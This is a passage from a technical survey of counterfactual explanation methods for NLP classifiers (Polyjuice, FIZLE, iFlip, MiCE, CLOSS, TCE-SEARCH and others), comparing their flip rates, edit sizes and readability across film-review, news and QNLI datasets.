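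Users can also mark blanks where the changes should go, and Polyjuice then works much like an infilling method. If they give only the sentence, the model chooses both the code and the blanks.

Wu and colleagues' model tends to change few words, mostly because it was trained on pairs of sentences that differ only slightly. They combined six existing collections of paired sentences with pairs they found in other datasets, keeping only those with a small edit distance. This gave 186,451 pairs, which they turned into 657,144 training examples by placing the blanks in different ways.

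In a test on 300 sentences, Polyjuice's outputs had an average edit distance of 0.25 from the originals, compared with 0.70 for GPT-2 without the extra training. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the training, because plain GPT-2 received only the opening words of each sentence and could not have copied the rest. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT used here to fill in single words, had an average distance of only 0.14, but its outputs were less varied.

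Some combinations of codes and blanks produced nonsense, so Wu and colleagues added a filter. It drops any output whose log-probability under GPT-2 is more than 10 points below the original's, which means the output is over 22,000 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. Crowd workers then judged that 76% to 86% of the outputs, depending on the dataset, were likely written by a native speaker.

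Polyjuice generates altered sentences without using the model being explained. Wu and colleagues wanted one pool of these sentences for several uses, including training data and error analysis, and a changed label was only one of the relationships that interested them. An edit that leaves the label unchanged can also be informative. If a sentiment classifier still gives a positive label after "It is great for kids" becomes "It is scary for kids", that suggests a fault in the classifier.

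To explain a decision, someone therefore has to run the classifier being explained on the finished sentences and pick out those that change its label. Many of the sentences will not change it. Crowd workers who labelled Polyjuice's outputs for three tasks gave between 40% and 63% of them the same label as the original, and a reasonably accurate classifier would often agree with these human labels.

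The chance of finding a counterfactual also depends on how many candidates the method generates. If each has a 30% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, three candidates give a 66% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%. A flip rate for Polyjuice is therefore hard to interpret without the number of candidates generated per input.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether the result reflects the explained model at all, since that model serves only as a filter. The filter is enough to establish validity, because it checks the label directly. It is a weaker basis for finding the words that matter, because the search covers only changes that GPT-2 proposed. If the filter keeps the sentences that change the prediction most, as the survey describes, it may also miss a smaller edit that would have changed the label.

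Polyjuice needs examples of counterfactuals for training, but these do not have to come from the task at hand, and Wu and colleagues deliberately left out data related to their own tests. *TIGTEC* objects that many classification tasks lack such examples, which is therefore only partly right. A more basic limit is that none of Polyjuice's control codes specifies a target label, so a user can ask for a negation but not for a sports article to become a business article.

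### Prompting a large language model

Large language models removed the need for sentence pairs, since a user can describe the edit. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIZLE, which has two forms. In the naive form, the language model receives the text, the classifier's label, a target label and an instruction to change the label with minimal edits. In the guided form, the model first lists the words that caused the label, then receives a second prompt to change only a minimal set of those words.

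In both forms, the generator's only information about the explained model is the label, so its list of important words is a guess about which words led the model to that label.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested FIZLE by using seven language models to explain DistilBERT classifiers. These are some of the results for IMDb film reviews. The edit distance is the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text, so 1 would mean a complete rewrite.

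| Generator | Labels changed | Embedding similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 96.9% | 0.25 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4, naive | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2% | 0.89 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o, naive | 99.6% | 0.72 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4o, guided | 93.6% | 0.85 | 0.389 |

Polyjuice changed nearly every label by rewriting nearly all of each review. It probably rewrote so much because it was trained on pairs of single sentences, and these reviews are much longer. McAleese and Keane found that it changed only 35% of labels on single-sentence reviews.

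The guided prompt, which restricts the edit to listed words, gave a smaller edit distance than the naive prompt in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven language models and three datasets. The restriction also tended to lower validity, as the naive prompt changed more labels in 17 of the 21. With the naive prompt, GPT-4o changed more than twice as much of each review as GPT-4, so a newer model does not necessarily edit less.

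Language models also tend to improve the style of what they rewrite, which conflicts with an instruction to change little. McAleese and Keane noticed that for single-sentence reviews, the language-model methods with the lowest similarity to the original had the best perplexity. For methods that substitute individual words, more substitutions usually worsened perplexity.

FLARE, another prompting method from 2024, adds a step before the list of words. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method in three steps: the language model names latent features of the text, finds the words linked to them, and makes minimal changes to those words. "Latent" here describes qualities the text does not state outright, not vectors. For the Polanski sentence, the feature might be admiration for the film, the linked word "best" and the replacement "worst". An instruction again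 encourages the model to make few changes.

A language model that follows such instructions relies on its own criteria for the target label, which may differ from the classifier's. *Truth or Twist?* compared different judges of whether a label had changed. In a sample of 45 film-review sentences that Llama 3 70B had edited with FIZLE, people found a changed label in 42%. Llama 3 70B, judging its own edits, found one in about 86%. Neither judge can replace the classifier being explained, but the gap shows that it is unsafe to assume an edit changed the label just because the generator was instructed to change it.

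### Sending failed edits back

iFlip, from 2026, checks each edit against the explained model and returns the failures to the generator. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe the following loop. The generator G receives the text x, its label y and a target label y′, and writes a first attempt x′₀. If the explained model gives x′₀ the target label, the search ends. Otherwise the generator tries again, up to five times:

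$$x'_k = G(x,\; x'_{k-1},\; y,\; y',\; r_k),$$

where r_k is feedback on the previous attempt. The feedback takes one of these forms:

- **Confidence:** the probability that the explained model gives to its current label.
- **Attribution:** a list of the most influential words, according to SHAP, LIME or one of two similar tools.
- **Written feedback:** a critique that the generator writes of its own edit.
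- **Combined:** confidence, SHAP and written feedback together.

Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with three other prompting methods. One was naive FIZLE. CGG gives the generator the most important quarter of the words along with some worked examples. Causal What-Ifs lets the generator revise its edit repeatedly, without outside feedback and without stopping at the first success. With LLaMA 3.3 70B as the generator and BERT as the explained model, the results for film reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AG News) were:

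| Method | IMDb: labels changed | Similarity | Perplexity | AG News: labels changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% | 0.869 | 52.8 | 52.6% | 0.694 | 122.4 |
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 0.868 | 34.9 | 41.6% | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 0.788 | 31.9 | 63.6% | 0.461 | 43.6 |
| iFlip, written | 99.6% | 0.895 | 36.9 | 90.0% | 0.527 | 63.9 |
| iFlip, combined | 100% | 0.896 | 34.5 | 97.5% | 0.460 | 66.3 |

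Labels were harder to change on a third dataset, SNLI. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. With the same generator, iFlip changed at most 59% of labels by editing the premise and 68% by editing the hypothesis, compared with at most 40% and 53% for the other methods.

Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all datasets and generators, iFlip changed 78.8% more labels than the other methods in relative terms, while similarity fell by only 4.95%. The loss of similarity was much larger for news, where combined feedback gave a similarity 35% below FIZLE's.

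In one of their examples, the original article reported that the mining company Gold Fields had won an appeal against a hostile takeover. After one round of refinement, BERT still labelled the edited version business news. After the next, it changed the label to world news. This last version didn't mention the takeover, which was the subject of the original article, and said that the appeal was about "international concerns" and had set off a worldwide debate on mining.

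Of the news texts that LLaMA edited with written feedback to change BERT's label, 78.2% also changed RoBERTa's label. The edits therefore seem to reflect what the topics mean in general more than anything particular to BERT.

The feedback accounts for less of the improvement than you might expect from the method's design. LLaMA averaged only 0.01 rounds of refinement on film reviews, so its first attempt nearly always succeeded. The gain over FIZLE on these reviews must come almost entirely from the first prompt, which includes a hint about the task.

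For news articles, FIZLE changed 30.8% of labels using OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The same model changed 74.2% when it could retry without feedback, and 80.2% with the best type of feedback. Retrying, stopping at the first success and using a different prompt explain most of the difference between FIZLE and the best result.

Wang and colleagues also tried attribution feedback with randomly chosen words. In 11 of 16 comparisons with OLMo 2, random words changed more labels than the words the attribution tools had picked. The researchers suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of keeping to the words they are given. Real attributions did have one advantage, leading to 11% fewer edits than feedback naming the *least* important words.

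Written feedback, which contains no measurement from inside the explained model, was the most effective single type on average. It was also slow, taking 17.9 hours on the news articles with OLMo 2, compared with 7.3 hours for confidence feedback. Three participants rated ten edited articles per method from 1 to 6 for how well they showed how to reach a different outcome. iFlip with written feedback averaged 5.1 and FIZLE averaged 2.9, but three participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

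iFlip's push towards few changes comes from its prompts and from the rule to stop at the first success. The first prompt asks for minimal changes, and the prompt for written feedback asks for the smallest edits that still achieve the target label. Two of the published refinement prompts also tell the generator to shrink an edit that has already reached the target label. With early stopping, the search ends before that last instruction could have any effect.

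When Wang and colleagues turned off early stopping for OLMo 2, the share of labels that changed fell in all 24 combinations of feedback and dataset. With confidence feedback on news articles, it fell from 78.4% to 50.7%. The extra rounds did not reliably bring the texts closer to the original. For film reviews, similarity to the original fell with every type of feedback.

Without early stopping, a run can reach the target label and then lose it. In one such run, the premise described a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the hypothesis was "A man making designs in the dirt outside". BERT labelled the pair neutral, and the target was contradiction.

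| Round | What the hypothesis said | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | a man makes designs in the dirt outside | 8 | neutral |
| 1 | the same, with "outdoors" for "outside" | 8 | neutral |
| 2 | a man cleans a spotless carpet indoors | 9 | contradiction |
| 3 | the same, while a man in a robe makes designs outside | 23 | neutral |
| 4 | the same, with a remark that this contradicts the original scene | 46 | neutral |
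| 5 | one man vacuums indoors and another makes designs outside, with a similar remark | 40 | neutral |

In round 3, the generator put the original scene back next to the new one, which removed the conflict with the premise. To restore the contradiction, it then added a statement that there was one, and BERT's label stayed the same.

Early stopping would have returned the text from round 2, which is valid but keeps only "A man" from the original and takes seven word edits. Changing "outside" to "indoors" would have taken one edit, but iFlip did not try this in any of the five rounds. It also has no step that puts original words back to check whether the label still holds.

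## What if the method masks first and then fills the gap?

A method that fills the gap can often change the label with fewer edits than removal needs. In the invented film classifier, removing "best" from the Polanski sentence only lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.2, so SEDC also has to remove "Polanski's". Suppose the same classifier gives "worst" a weight of −1.2. Replacing "best" with "worst" takes away 1.2 and adds −1.2:

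$$1.4 - 1.2 + (-1.2) = -1.0.$$

The label is now negative after one edit instead of two. Removing a word only removes evidence, while replacing it can also add evidence for the other label.

### When substitution needs fewer edits

In a linear classifier, removing a word with weight w_j lowers the score by w_j. Replacing it with a word v lowers the score by w_j − w_v, which is a larger drop when w_v is negative. If every word has an available replacement with zero or negative weight, substitution never needs more edits than removal, because replacing a word lowers the score at least as much as removing it.

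Filling the gap can also add evidence that the original text lacked. For example, replacing "long" with "best" makes "This is a long story" positive, which removing words could not do.

The advantage disappears if the available fillers are too similar to the original word. Suppose the only candidates for "best" are "finest" and "greatest", with weights of 0.9 and 1.0. The lowest score either can produce is 1.1, so removing the word gives a lower score.

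Substitution can also change the label by replacing a word that had no effect on the original decision, such as "one". If "unwatchable" has a weight of −1.5, putting it in place of "one" lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the label. This edit shows that the classifier responds to "unwatchable", but not why it originally labeled the review positive.

The search is also much larger. A seven-word sentence has 127 possible sets of words to remove, but about 27.5 billion possible edits if each word has 30 candidate replacements. Infilling methods therefore need a way to narrow down both the positions and the fillers.

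### Fillers from a thesaurus or from word vectors

Growing Net and Growing Language, both by Delaunay and colleagues, restrict which words can fill a gap and choose the positions at random. They list candidate replacements for each word, keeping only those with the same part of speech. They then make 2,000 copies of the text and replace one random word in each. If the classifier gives every copy the original label, they replace two words per copy, then three, and so on.

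Sampling random copies finds nearly every one-word solution on the candidate lists but can miss larger ones. A 20-word review with ten candidates per word has 200 possible single substitutions, and 2,000 random copies will cover almost all of them. The same review has 19,000 possible pairs of substitutions, and 2,000 copies will cover about 10% of those.

The two methods get their candidates from different sources. Growing Net takes synonyms, antonyms, and more general or more specific terms one step away in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. If several edits change the label, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original, according to WordNet.

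Growing Language replaces a word with others whose vectors are similar to its own. The similarity threshold starts at 0.8 or 0.9 (the description and the pseudocode differ) and falls in steps of 0.02, to about 0.4 at the lowest, until an edit changes the label. Word vectors tend to place opposites close together, which is useful here because it makes "worst" a candidate to replace "best".

Growing Language returns the edit with the fewest changes among those it has found, but its search order can lead it to replace more words than necessary. At each similarity threshold, it tries replacing one word, then two, and so on up to the whole text before it lowers the threshold. It can therefore replace five words with near-synonyms when replacing one word with a less similar one would have been enough.

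This may partly explain its answer to a text message offering a Sony DVD player as a quiz prize. Growing Language replaced ten words, turning "Sunshine Quiz" into "Europe John". Growing Net replaced fewer, but turned "DVD player" into "videodisc musician". WordNet lists a musician as one kind of player, and the method doesn't check whether that meaning fits the sentence.

A language model can make this check. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (2020) presents REP-SCD, which first masks the most important word. A masked language model then suggests fillers based on the surrounding words. REP-SCD keeps only those in a dictionary of words with the opposite sentiment, so each filler has to fit the sentence and oppose the original label.

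When no word meets both conditions, the method falls back on either removing words or inserting them. It also needs a suitable dictionary, which is easier to find for separating positive from negative financial news than for separating, for example, sports from business.

### Training a model to fill the gaps

MiCE learns which words go with each label instead of looking them up. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use T5, a language model pretrained to restore missing stretches of text. MiCE chooses the positions using gradients, which measure how strongly the explained model's score responds to small changes in each token's vector:

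$$\text{importance}(i) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_{i,k}} \right|.$$

Here z_y is the explained model's raw score for label y, and e_{i,k} is the k-th number in the vector for token i. Computing this requires access to the explained model's internals.

The method has two stages:

1. **Training.** MiCE masks between 20% and 55% of the tokens in each training text, starting with the most important, and puts the text's label in front. T5 learns to restore the missing words from the label and the remaining text.
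2. **Editing.** MiCE masks the most important tokens of the text it has to explain and puts the *other* label in front. T5 now fills the gaps with words that usually go with that label.

MiCE searches for the smallest share of tokens that must be masked for T5's replacements to change the classifier's label. It uses a binary search between 0% and 55%, trying a larger share after a failure and a smaller one after a success. At each share, T5 generates 15 versions of the text, and the classifier scores them. If none changes the label, MiCE continues from the three best-scoring versions, for up to three rounds.

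Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews (IMDb), newsgroup posts and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. They used it to explain versions of RoBERTa. The last three columns give the word-level edit distance as a share of the original length.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Words edited, full MiCE | Trained with random masks | T5 without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% | 36.0% |
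| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 26.1% | 37.8% | 41.8% |
| RACE | 91.5% | 33.1% | 44.0% | not tested |

The filler strongly affects how many words change. On film reviews, using T5 without the extra training more than doubled the size of the edits, though they still changed 99.5% of labels. Leaving out the label in either stage had a similar effect, with edits changing 33% to 37% of the words. A filler that isn't given the target label can still reach it by chance with enough gaps and attempts.

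Even the full method changes about one word in six, far more than the single word in the Polanski example. One reason is that the search is coarse. Ross and colleagues allow four levels of binary search, so the smallest share of tokens MiCE can mask is about 3.4%, or eight tokens in a typical review of 230. T5 may put some of the original words back, but MiCE doesn't check whether each remaining change is necessary. Ross and colleagues say the search takes too much computation for them to find irreducible edits.

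People who edited the same kind of reviews by hand changed almost as many words as MiCE. In 76 reviews where the human edit also changed the model's label, people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the original tokens that the human editors changed. Their edits need not match, because the people were trying to change the review's true sentiment, while MiCE makes edits only to change the model's label.

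Ross and colleagues measured readability by dividing a language model's loss on the edited text by its loss on the original, where 1 means equally natural. MiCE scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on the three datasets, so its edits were slightly more predictable to the model than the originals. However, both this model and the one that wrote the edits were versions of T5, which may have lowered the loss on the edits.

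Some of the shortest edits were the most informative. In one very positive review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's label changed to negative. Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 reviews in which MiCE changed at most 5% of the words. When the target label was negative, the words it removed most disproportionately included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The classifier apparently relies heavily on the rating when there is one.

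### Testing substitutions in combination

MiCE fills all the gaps at once, so its edits don't show which of the new words were needed. CLOSS, a three-step method from *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021), builds the edit one substitution at a time.

The first step finds candidate words. CLOSS takes the vectors E of the original tokens and adjusts them to new vectors E′ that lead the explained model M to the target label y′:

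$$\min_{E'} \; \text{CE}(M(E'), y') + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|.$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The second term discourages changes and tends to leave most vectors unchanged. After each of 30 adjustment steps, CLOSS feeds the vectors into a language model, which adds one new candidate per position.

The second step estimates how useful each candidate is in combination with others. CLOSS keeps only the positions with the highest gradient scores, then tests random sets of substitutions. The value V(L) of a set L is how far it moves the explained model's score towards the target label. The Shapley value of a substitution s is then

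$$SV(s) = \text{average } V(L) \text{ with } s \;-\; \text{average } V(L) \text{ without } s.$$

Each test counts towards every substitution in the set. With the default settings, 300 tests are enough to evaluate each candidate five times on average, however long the text is.

In the third step, CLOSS starts from the original text and adds the substitutions with the highest Shapley values. It keeps the 15 best partial edits at each stage, ranked by the probability of the target label minus the share of tokens changed. It stops at the first edit that changes the label, or after changing 15% of the tokens without success.

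On film reviews averaging 57 words, CLOSS failed in about 4% of cases and changed about 3% of the tokens in the rest, or roughly two per review. MiCE's 17.3% is not directly comparable, because MiCE was tested on reviews about four times as long and had no such limit. Without the Shapley values, CLOSS changed 5% to 6% of the tokens and failed more than twice as often.

The classifier switched its label for one review of a *Columbo* episode to negative when CLOSS replaced "best" with "worst", although the rest of the review still praised the plot and the actors. As with the change from 7/10 to 4/10, changing very few words can make a text contradict itself. A human reader would probably still call the review mostly positive, so the edit is better evidence about the classifier than about reviews.

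CLOSS can also add evidence unrelated to sentiment. In a second task, the classifier had to decide whether a passage answered a question. One question asked who the commentators for a broadcast were, but the passage mentioned only an agreement about the broadcast. Replacing "commentators" with "agreements" made the question meaningless, yet the classifier then decided that the passage answered it. The classifier seems to rely on words that the question and the passage share.

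Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, combine several kinds of edit in one search, TCE-SEARCH. It can do the following at each step:

- replace or insert a word suggested by a masked language model that they trained on texts with the target label,
- replace a word with one from a bank of ten words that are unusually common in texts with the target label,
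- replace a word with its WordNet antonym, if the task is sentiment, or
- remove a word.

A language model discards any text that looks much less natural than the original. TCE-SEARCH then continues from the text t with the lowest value of

$$(1-w)\,d(x,t) + w \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\tau - p(t)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where d is the distance from the original x, p(t) is the probability of the target label and τ is the probability required. With w = 1, the search ignores distance and looks for any valid edit. It then repeats with w halved each time, so closeness counts for more, and keeps the best edit so far.

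TCE-SEARCH doesn't need gradients, and users can change the distance measure without retraining. It also always returns a valid result, because it starts with the closest training text that already has the target label.

That fallback may explain TCE-SEARCH's mixed results against MiCE. When explaining the same RoBERTa classifier, it edited a smaller share of the words than MiCE in short film-review sentences (20.7% against 25.6%), but a larger share in Yelp reviews of up to 256 words (56% against 26.6%). If the search runs out of time on a long review, it returns a different review from the training data, which will share few words with the original.

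Gilo and Markovitch also had three annotators rate each of 50 film-review sentences and its counterfactual from 1 (not a movie review) to 5 (a movie review). The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Fifty pairs are too few to show that the two are equally natural. The question was also whether a text was a film review, not whether it read well. One counterfactual in the paper replaces "dull" with "entertaining" in "this beautifully animated epic is never dull". The new sentence is clearly about a film, but a critic would be unlikely to write it.

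### Prompting with the important words

Newer methods give the important words or the masked text to a large language model. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) includes a prompt with a masked review. The model has to replace each mask with a word or short phrase that makes the overall sentiment positive, and leave everything else unchanged. Only the instruction keeps the model from changing other words, so someone still has to check that they stayed the same.

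Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) don't mask the text in *FITCF*. They started from a problem with FIZLE's guided prompt, in which the language model names the important words itself. When they tried this with Llama 3 8B on news articles, 64.5% of the lists included words that were not in the article.

FitCF finds the important words in a text from a BERT classifier's attribution scores, such as LIME or SHAP. It uses these words to generate counterfactuals for a varied selection of texts and keeps those that change BERT's label. It then gives the language model a new text and its important words, along with eight or ten of the earlier texts and their counterfactuals as examples.

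These are some of the results with LIME. The edit distance is the number of word edits divided by the original length, so it can exceed 1.

| Generator | Method | News: labels changed | Edit distance | Film reviews: labels changed | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FIZLE | 93.5% | 0.61 | 95.5% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | FitCF | 95.5% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | FIZLE | 49.0% | 1.14 | 86.8% | 0.66 |
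| Qwen2.5 32B | FitCF | 56.0% | 0.79 | 89.5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FIZLE | 21.5% | 0.22 | 92.0% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FitCF | 45.0% | 0.35 | 96.5% | 0.41 |

FitCF changed more labels than FIZLE in all six comparisons and made smaller edits in five. But FitCF doesn't restrict its edits to the important words. Edits of half the text or more are typical of a generative method rather than an infilling one.

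The worked examples contributed more than the important words. With Qwen2.5 72B on news articles, leaving out the important words lowered the share of changed labels from 45.0% to 40.7%, while halving the number of examples lowered it to 18.0%.

The flip rates also don't show whether the final edits changed BERT's predictions. Wang and colleagues used BERT to check the worked examples, but they checked each final edit with the language model that wrote it. The important words therefore explain the decisions of a different model from the one used to measure the flip rates. Using FitCF to explain BERT would require running BERT on the final edits as well.

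### How transparent is the filler?

Delaunay and colleagues place methods on a spectrum according to how well a person can follow the search.

| Class | How the method makes its changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully transparent | edits words, for reasons a person can look up | SEDC, Growing Net |
| Partially transparent | edits words, but a black box proposes the fillers | Growing Language, MiCE, REP-SCD |
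| Partially opaque | changes vectors, under a readable instruction | Polyjuice, GYC |
| Fully opaque | changes vectors, with no such instruction | xSPELLS, cfGAN |

CLOSS, which is not on their spectrum, is hard to place. It changes vectors to find its candidates, like an opaque method, but then searches through individual word substitutions, like a transparent one.

As the Polanski sentence showed, a search that is easy to follow doesn't guarantee a readable edit. A black-box filler can even make edits easier to read, as the language model in CLOSS did. Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with a version of HotFlip, which picks replacements by their effect on the classifier and ignores whether they fit the sentence. When people ranked three methods for grammar from 1 (best) to 3, CLOSS averaged 1.54 and HotFlip 2.50.

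Running the classifier on an edit is enough to verify it, even if the filler is opaque. It is harder to find out which alternatives the method never tried. If the method returns a four-word edit, or no edit, the classifier may need that much evidence, or the filler may not have produced the right word.

Pope and Fern's tests show that this matters in practice. Raising the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300 cut CLOSS's failures on film reviews from about 4% to below 0.5%. So most of these reviews did have a valid edit within the 15% limit, and CLOSS had missed it. Pope and Fern conclude that many failures happen because the candidate lists contain no words that can change the label. (A wider search also helped, reducing failures to just under 1%.)

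The words that fit a sentence best may not be the ones that change its label. Gilo and Markovitch drew replacements from a language model, antonyms and word banks, which are simple lists of typical words. When they removed the word banks, edits became longer on all eight datasets, because the lists had supplied opposing evidence that the language model did not. For film plots, where the task was to identify the genre, edits grew from 27% to 46% of the words. Removing the antonyms instead made no significant difference.

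Some fillers also can't leave a gap empty. CLOSS can only make substitutions, and in one review it changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series". Pope and Fern suggest that it distorts words like this because it can't remove them. The edit has the effect of a removal, but it looks as if the classifier treats "lovedoo" as negative.

The filler's tendencies can even look like those of the model being explained. Ross and colleagues trained a flawed model for the reading questions. In 10% of the training passages, they put "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer, so that the model would learn to rely on the phrase. Its accuracy was 84%, the same as the normal model's, so accuracy did not reveal the flaw. MiCE inserted the phrase in 17.2% of its edits.

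No removal method could have found this, because the phrase was usually absent from the passages. But MiCE normally trains T5 on the same data as the explained model. If it did so here, T5 could have learned to write the phrase next to the right answer whether or not the explained model used it. Ross and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appeared in edits for the normal model. Running the same T5 on both models would show how much of the 17.2% came from the explained model's flaw and how much from T5.

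## What happens when the families are tested on the same texts?

Most of the figures so far are hard to compare because each comes from a paper that tests a new method on texts and classifiers chosen for that paper. A few studies run methods from different families on the same texts.

### Headlines, text messages and film reviews

The versions of the Polanski sentence come from the widest of these comparisons, by Delaunay and colleagues. It covers one masking method (SEDC), two infilling methods they designed themselves (Growing Net and Growing Language) and three generative methods (Polyjuice, xSPELLS and cfGAN).

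The study has three tasks: telling fake news headlines from real ones, spam text messages from harmless ones, and positive film-review sentences from negative ones. The texts are short, averaging 12, 19 and 21 words. For each task, Delaunay and colleagues trained a random forest (which combines the votes of 500 decision trees), a simple neural network that works from word counts or tf-idf scores, and DistilBERT. They then used each method to explain 100 decisions by each classifier.

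The table gives the share of labels changed and the average time per text. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the classifiers.

| Method | Headlines | Text messages | Film reviews | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 82–100% | 42–56% | 92–98% | 12–31 |
| Growing Net | 80–90% | 29–84% | 90–98% | 1–11 |
| Growing Language | 77–84% | 17–61% | 92% | 34–88 |
| Polyjuice | 21–26% | 14–17% | 29–33% | 29–82 |
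| xSPELLS | 68–78% | 91–98% | 76–91% | 16–219 |
| cfGAN | 9–18% | 3–14% | 48–50% | 1 |

With only 100 texts per classifier, a gap of less than about ten points between two methods could be due to chance. The film review results therefore give little basis for ranking SEDC, Growing Net and Growing Language. Polyjuice and cfGAN did much worse than the rest, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

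cfGAN's rate for film reviews is about what you would expect from text that has nothing to do with the input. If a classifier labels half of all texts positive, an unrelated text will get the opposite label about half the time.

The usual order was reversed on text messages, where xSPELLS did far better than SEDC. Delaunay and colleagues attribute this to the special characters and informal spelling. In their example, a message about a quiz prize, Growing Net left "Wkly", "Txt" and "ansr" unchanged, and WordNet probably has no useful replacements for such words.

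A likely reason for SEDC's low rate is that "harmless" is a default label, which removing words often can't change, whereas xSPELLS can write a new message that includes the missing evidence. Spelling doesn't explain the low rate, because SEDC can blank any word.

### How far the edits stray

Delaunay and colleagues measured how far the closest counterfactual for each text was from the original, using Levenshtein distance and embedding similarity. Their plots show that Growing Net did particularly well on both measures and that xSPELLS changed the texts most. Polyjuice produced some sentences close to the original and others far from it.

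One of the headlines was "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall". cfGAN found no counterfactual for it. The other methods returned the following, with capital letters ignored in the count:

| Method | Output | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | MASK MASK MASK For Political Asylum In Moneygall | 3 |
| Growing Net | Obama To hold For Political Asylum In Moneygall | 1 |
| Growing Language | Obama To Apply For Hilarious Asylum In Moneygall | 1 |
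| Polyjuice | Obama is expected To apply for political asylum in Guantanamo Bay | 4 |
| xSPELLS | why most states are struggling to | 8 |

Neither of the one-word edits reads well, and Polyjuice's headline is the most natural. The xSPELLS output is useless as an explanation because it shares only the word "to" with the original.

SEDC's edits moved further from the original as the classifiers became more complex. This fits the theory, which guarantees that SEDC finds the smallest set of words to remove only when the classifier is linear. DistilBERT also processes words in context, so the words left after a removal may still be enough to support the label.

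Part of the increase could come from the implementation. Delaunay and colleagues adapted SEDC to work with classifiers that give a label but no probability. Without a probability, the search has no measure of which removals bring the text closer to a different label, so it may remove words that don't matter, as it seems to have done with "to" in the headline.

A GPT language model scored the texts for readability. cfGAN scored best, SEDC and Polyjuice scored worst, and the other three were close together in between. SEDC's poor score is unsurprising because its texts contain blanks. cfGAN's score is harder to believe, because its version of the quiz message begins "##cher week wk mobile two!", where "##cher" is a fragment of a word.

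The French original of the study, *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire*, from a 2023 journal issue, adds significance tests. Every difference in perplexity between two methods was significant, except those among Growing Net, Growing Language and xSPELLS. cfGAN's lead is therefore unlikely to be chance, which leaves the measure itself as the likely culprit. (Both versions describe the score as a mean squared error, which is not how perplexity is normally calculated.)

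The running times are also hard to generalise from. SEDC needed 12 to 31 seconds for texts of about 20 words or fewer, while Ramon and colleagues reported medians of 0.1 seconds or less. xSPELLS took 16 to 24 seconds with DistilBERT but 84 to 219 seconds with the two simpler classifiers, although DistilBERT should be the slowest of the three to run. These gaps probably reflect code and hardware more than the methods. Growing Net was still fast with every classifier and, unlike cfGAN, needs no training beforehand.

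### Replacing words or rewriting the sentence

McAleese and Keane compared two kinds of methods, those that replace individual words and those that have a language model write the sentence. They used two BERT classifiers and 1,000 texts for each. One classifier labels short film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The other decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a given question, using the QNLI dataset.

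HotFlip and CLOSS, the two word-replacement methods, could change at most 30% of the tokens. McAleese and Keane used a simpler version of CLOSS that doesn't adjust vectors, and they ran both forms of FIZLE with GPT-4-Turbo. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of Levenshtein distance to text length, so a higher score means the text is closer to the original. Perplexity is computed with GPT-2, and the figures are medians.

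| Method | SST-2: labels changed | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: labels changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

Polyjuice's flip rate of 35% is close to the 29% to 33% that Delaunay and colleagues found for film reviews. The two teams used different classifiers and settings, but SST-2 draws on the same collection of review sentences. Polyjuice's low flip rate on short reviews therefore seems stable.

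FIZLE did well on reviews but failed on most of the question pairs in QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that each word's importance in QNLI is hard to judge without the classifier's gradients, which HotFlip and CLOSS can use but FIZLE can't. A language model can guess that "best" matters in a film review, because the classifier probably uses the word much as people do.

A QNLI classifier may not decide as people would. Pope and Fern's example of the meaningless question about "agreements" suggested that their classifier relied on words shared by the question and the passage. An edit that removes the answer but keeps those shared words would make sense to a person and yet might not change the label.

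On QNLI, Polyjuice often wrote only a question, so McAleese and Keane had to add the answer sentence back to make the output usable.

### Why rewriting lowers perplexity

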